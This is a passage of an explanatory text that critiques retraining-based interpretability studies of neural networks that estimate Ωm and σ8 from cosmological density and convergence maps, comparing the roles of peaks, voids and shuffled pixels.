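Cutting the voids removes many pixels because voids fill much of the map. To account for this, the researchers plotted R² against the fraction of pixels that remained. At the same fraction, networks given only the densest pixels did at least as well as networks given only the emptiest ones, and the densest pixels did particularly well for σ8. Dense regions thus contain more information per pixel, and voids matter partly because they cover so much of the map.

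As a control, the researchers took maps from gravity-only simulations and replaced the same number of pixels at random positions. Networks trained on these maps did worse than those trained after a density cut. The researchers conclude that connected structures such as voids and filaments contain information.

However, replacing pixels at random breaks up a map more than a density cut that removes the same number. This network's filters cover patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and if half of all pixels are replaced at random, only about one patch in 65,000 remains intact. A density cut that removes half of the pixels leaves large connected areas untouched. A fairer control would remove connected regions of similar sizes and shapes, for example using the outlines of voids in a different map.

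The researchers point out a more serious limitation, which Remove and Retrain shares. The patches of random values have the same shapes as the regions they replaced. Removing a halo, for example, destroys its internal structure but leaves a patch of noise at its position. The good performance without dense pixels may therefore depend partly on the positions of the halos.

Training another network on maps with only two values, one for removed pixels and one for the rest, would show how much it can learn from the outlines alone. If that network did nearly as well, the densities inside the remaining regions would add little.

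### A second retraining study

Aymerich, Kacprzak and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on convergence maps in *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*. They divided the pixels into low, middle and high values of κ, covering about 20%, 60% and 20% of the area, and trained networks on one or two of these groups at a time. They measured how tightly each network could constrain Ωm and σ8 instead of using R².

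In noisy maps, the middle group was the least informative on its own, although it covered most of each map. This supports the earlier finding that extreme values matter, and multiplication by κ cannot have produced this result. But adding the middle group to either extreme improved the results considerably. Aymerich and colleagues suggest that peaks or voids alone are small, disconnected patches, and that the middle group restores information about larger structures. Combining the peaks with information from the power spectrum worked about as well as using the full map, which supports their explanation.

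In maps without noise, Aymerich and colleagues found that peaks were the most important, while Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues had found that voids were. Aymerich and colleagues smoothed their maps more strongly than the earlier group did, which blurs small structures, and used galaxies at four distances instead of one. They also measured what a new network could learn from each region, rather than how sensitive one trained network was to it. These measures can disagree, because a network can be very sensitive to voids even if another could do as well using only peaks.

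The replaced pixels are a problem here too. Aymerich and colleagues gave them a fixed value far outside the normal range, so the outline of every replaced region was clearly visible.

They also shuffled all the pixels, but retrained the network afterwards. Its estimates were still useful, about as good as those from the power spectrum. The result may not carry over to the CAMELS maps, which are smaller and have no noise, but it shows that shuffled pixels can contain a lot of information that a network trained only on normal maps might not be able to use.

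Some of the results can't be explained by the amount of information in the input alone. In the maps without noise, a network that received only the peaks did as well as one that received the full map, but adding power-spectrum information to the peaks made its estimates much worse. The network could have ignored the addition. Presenting the noisy maps as waves of different sizes, which loses no information, also made the estimates worse. Retraining therefore also measures how easily a particular kind of network learns from a particular kind of input.

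Aymerich and colleagues trained only one network for each change because training takes a lot of computation. Their error bars do not include variation between training runs, so small gaps between two regions may be due to chance. Training several networks for only the most important comparisons, such as peaks against voids, would test this with less computation than repeating every comparison.
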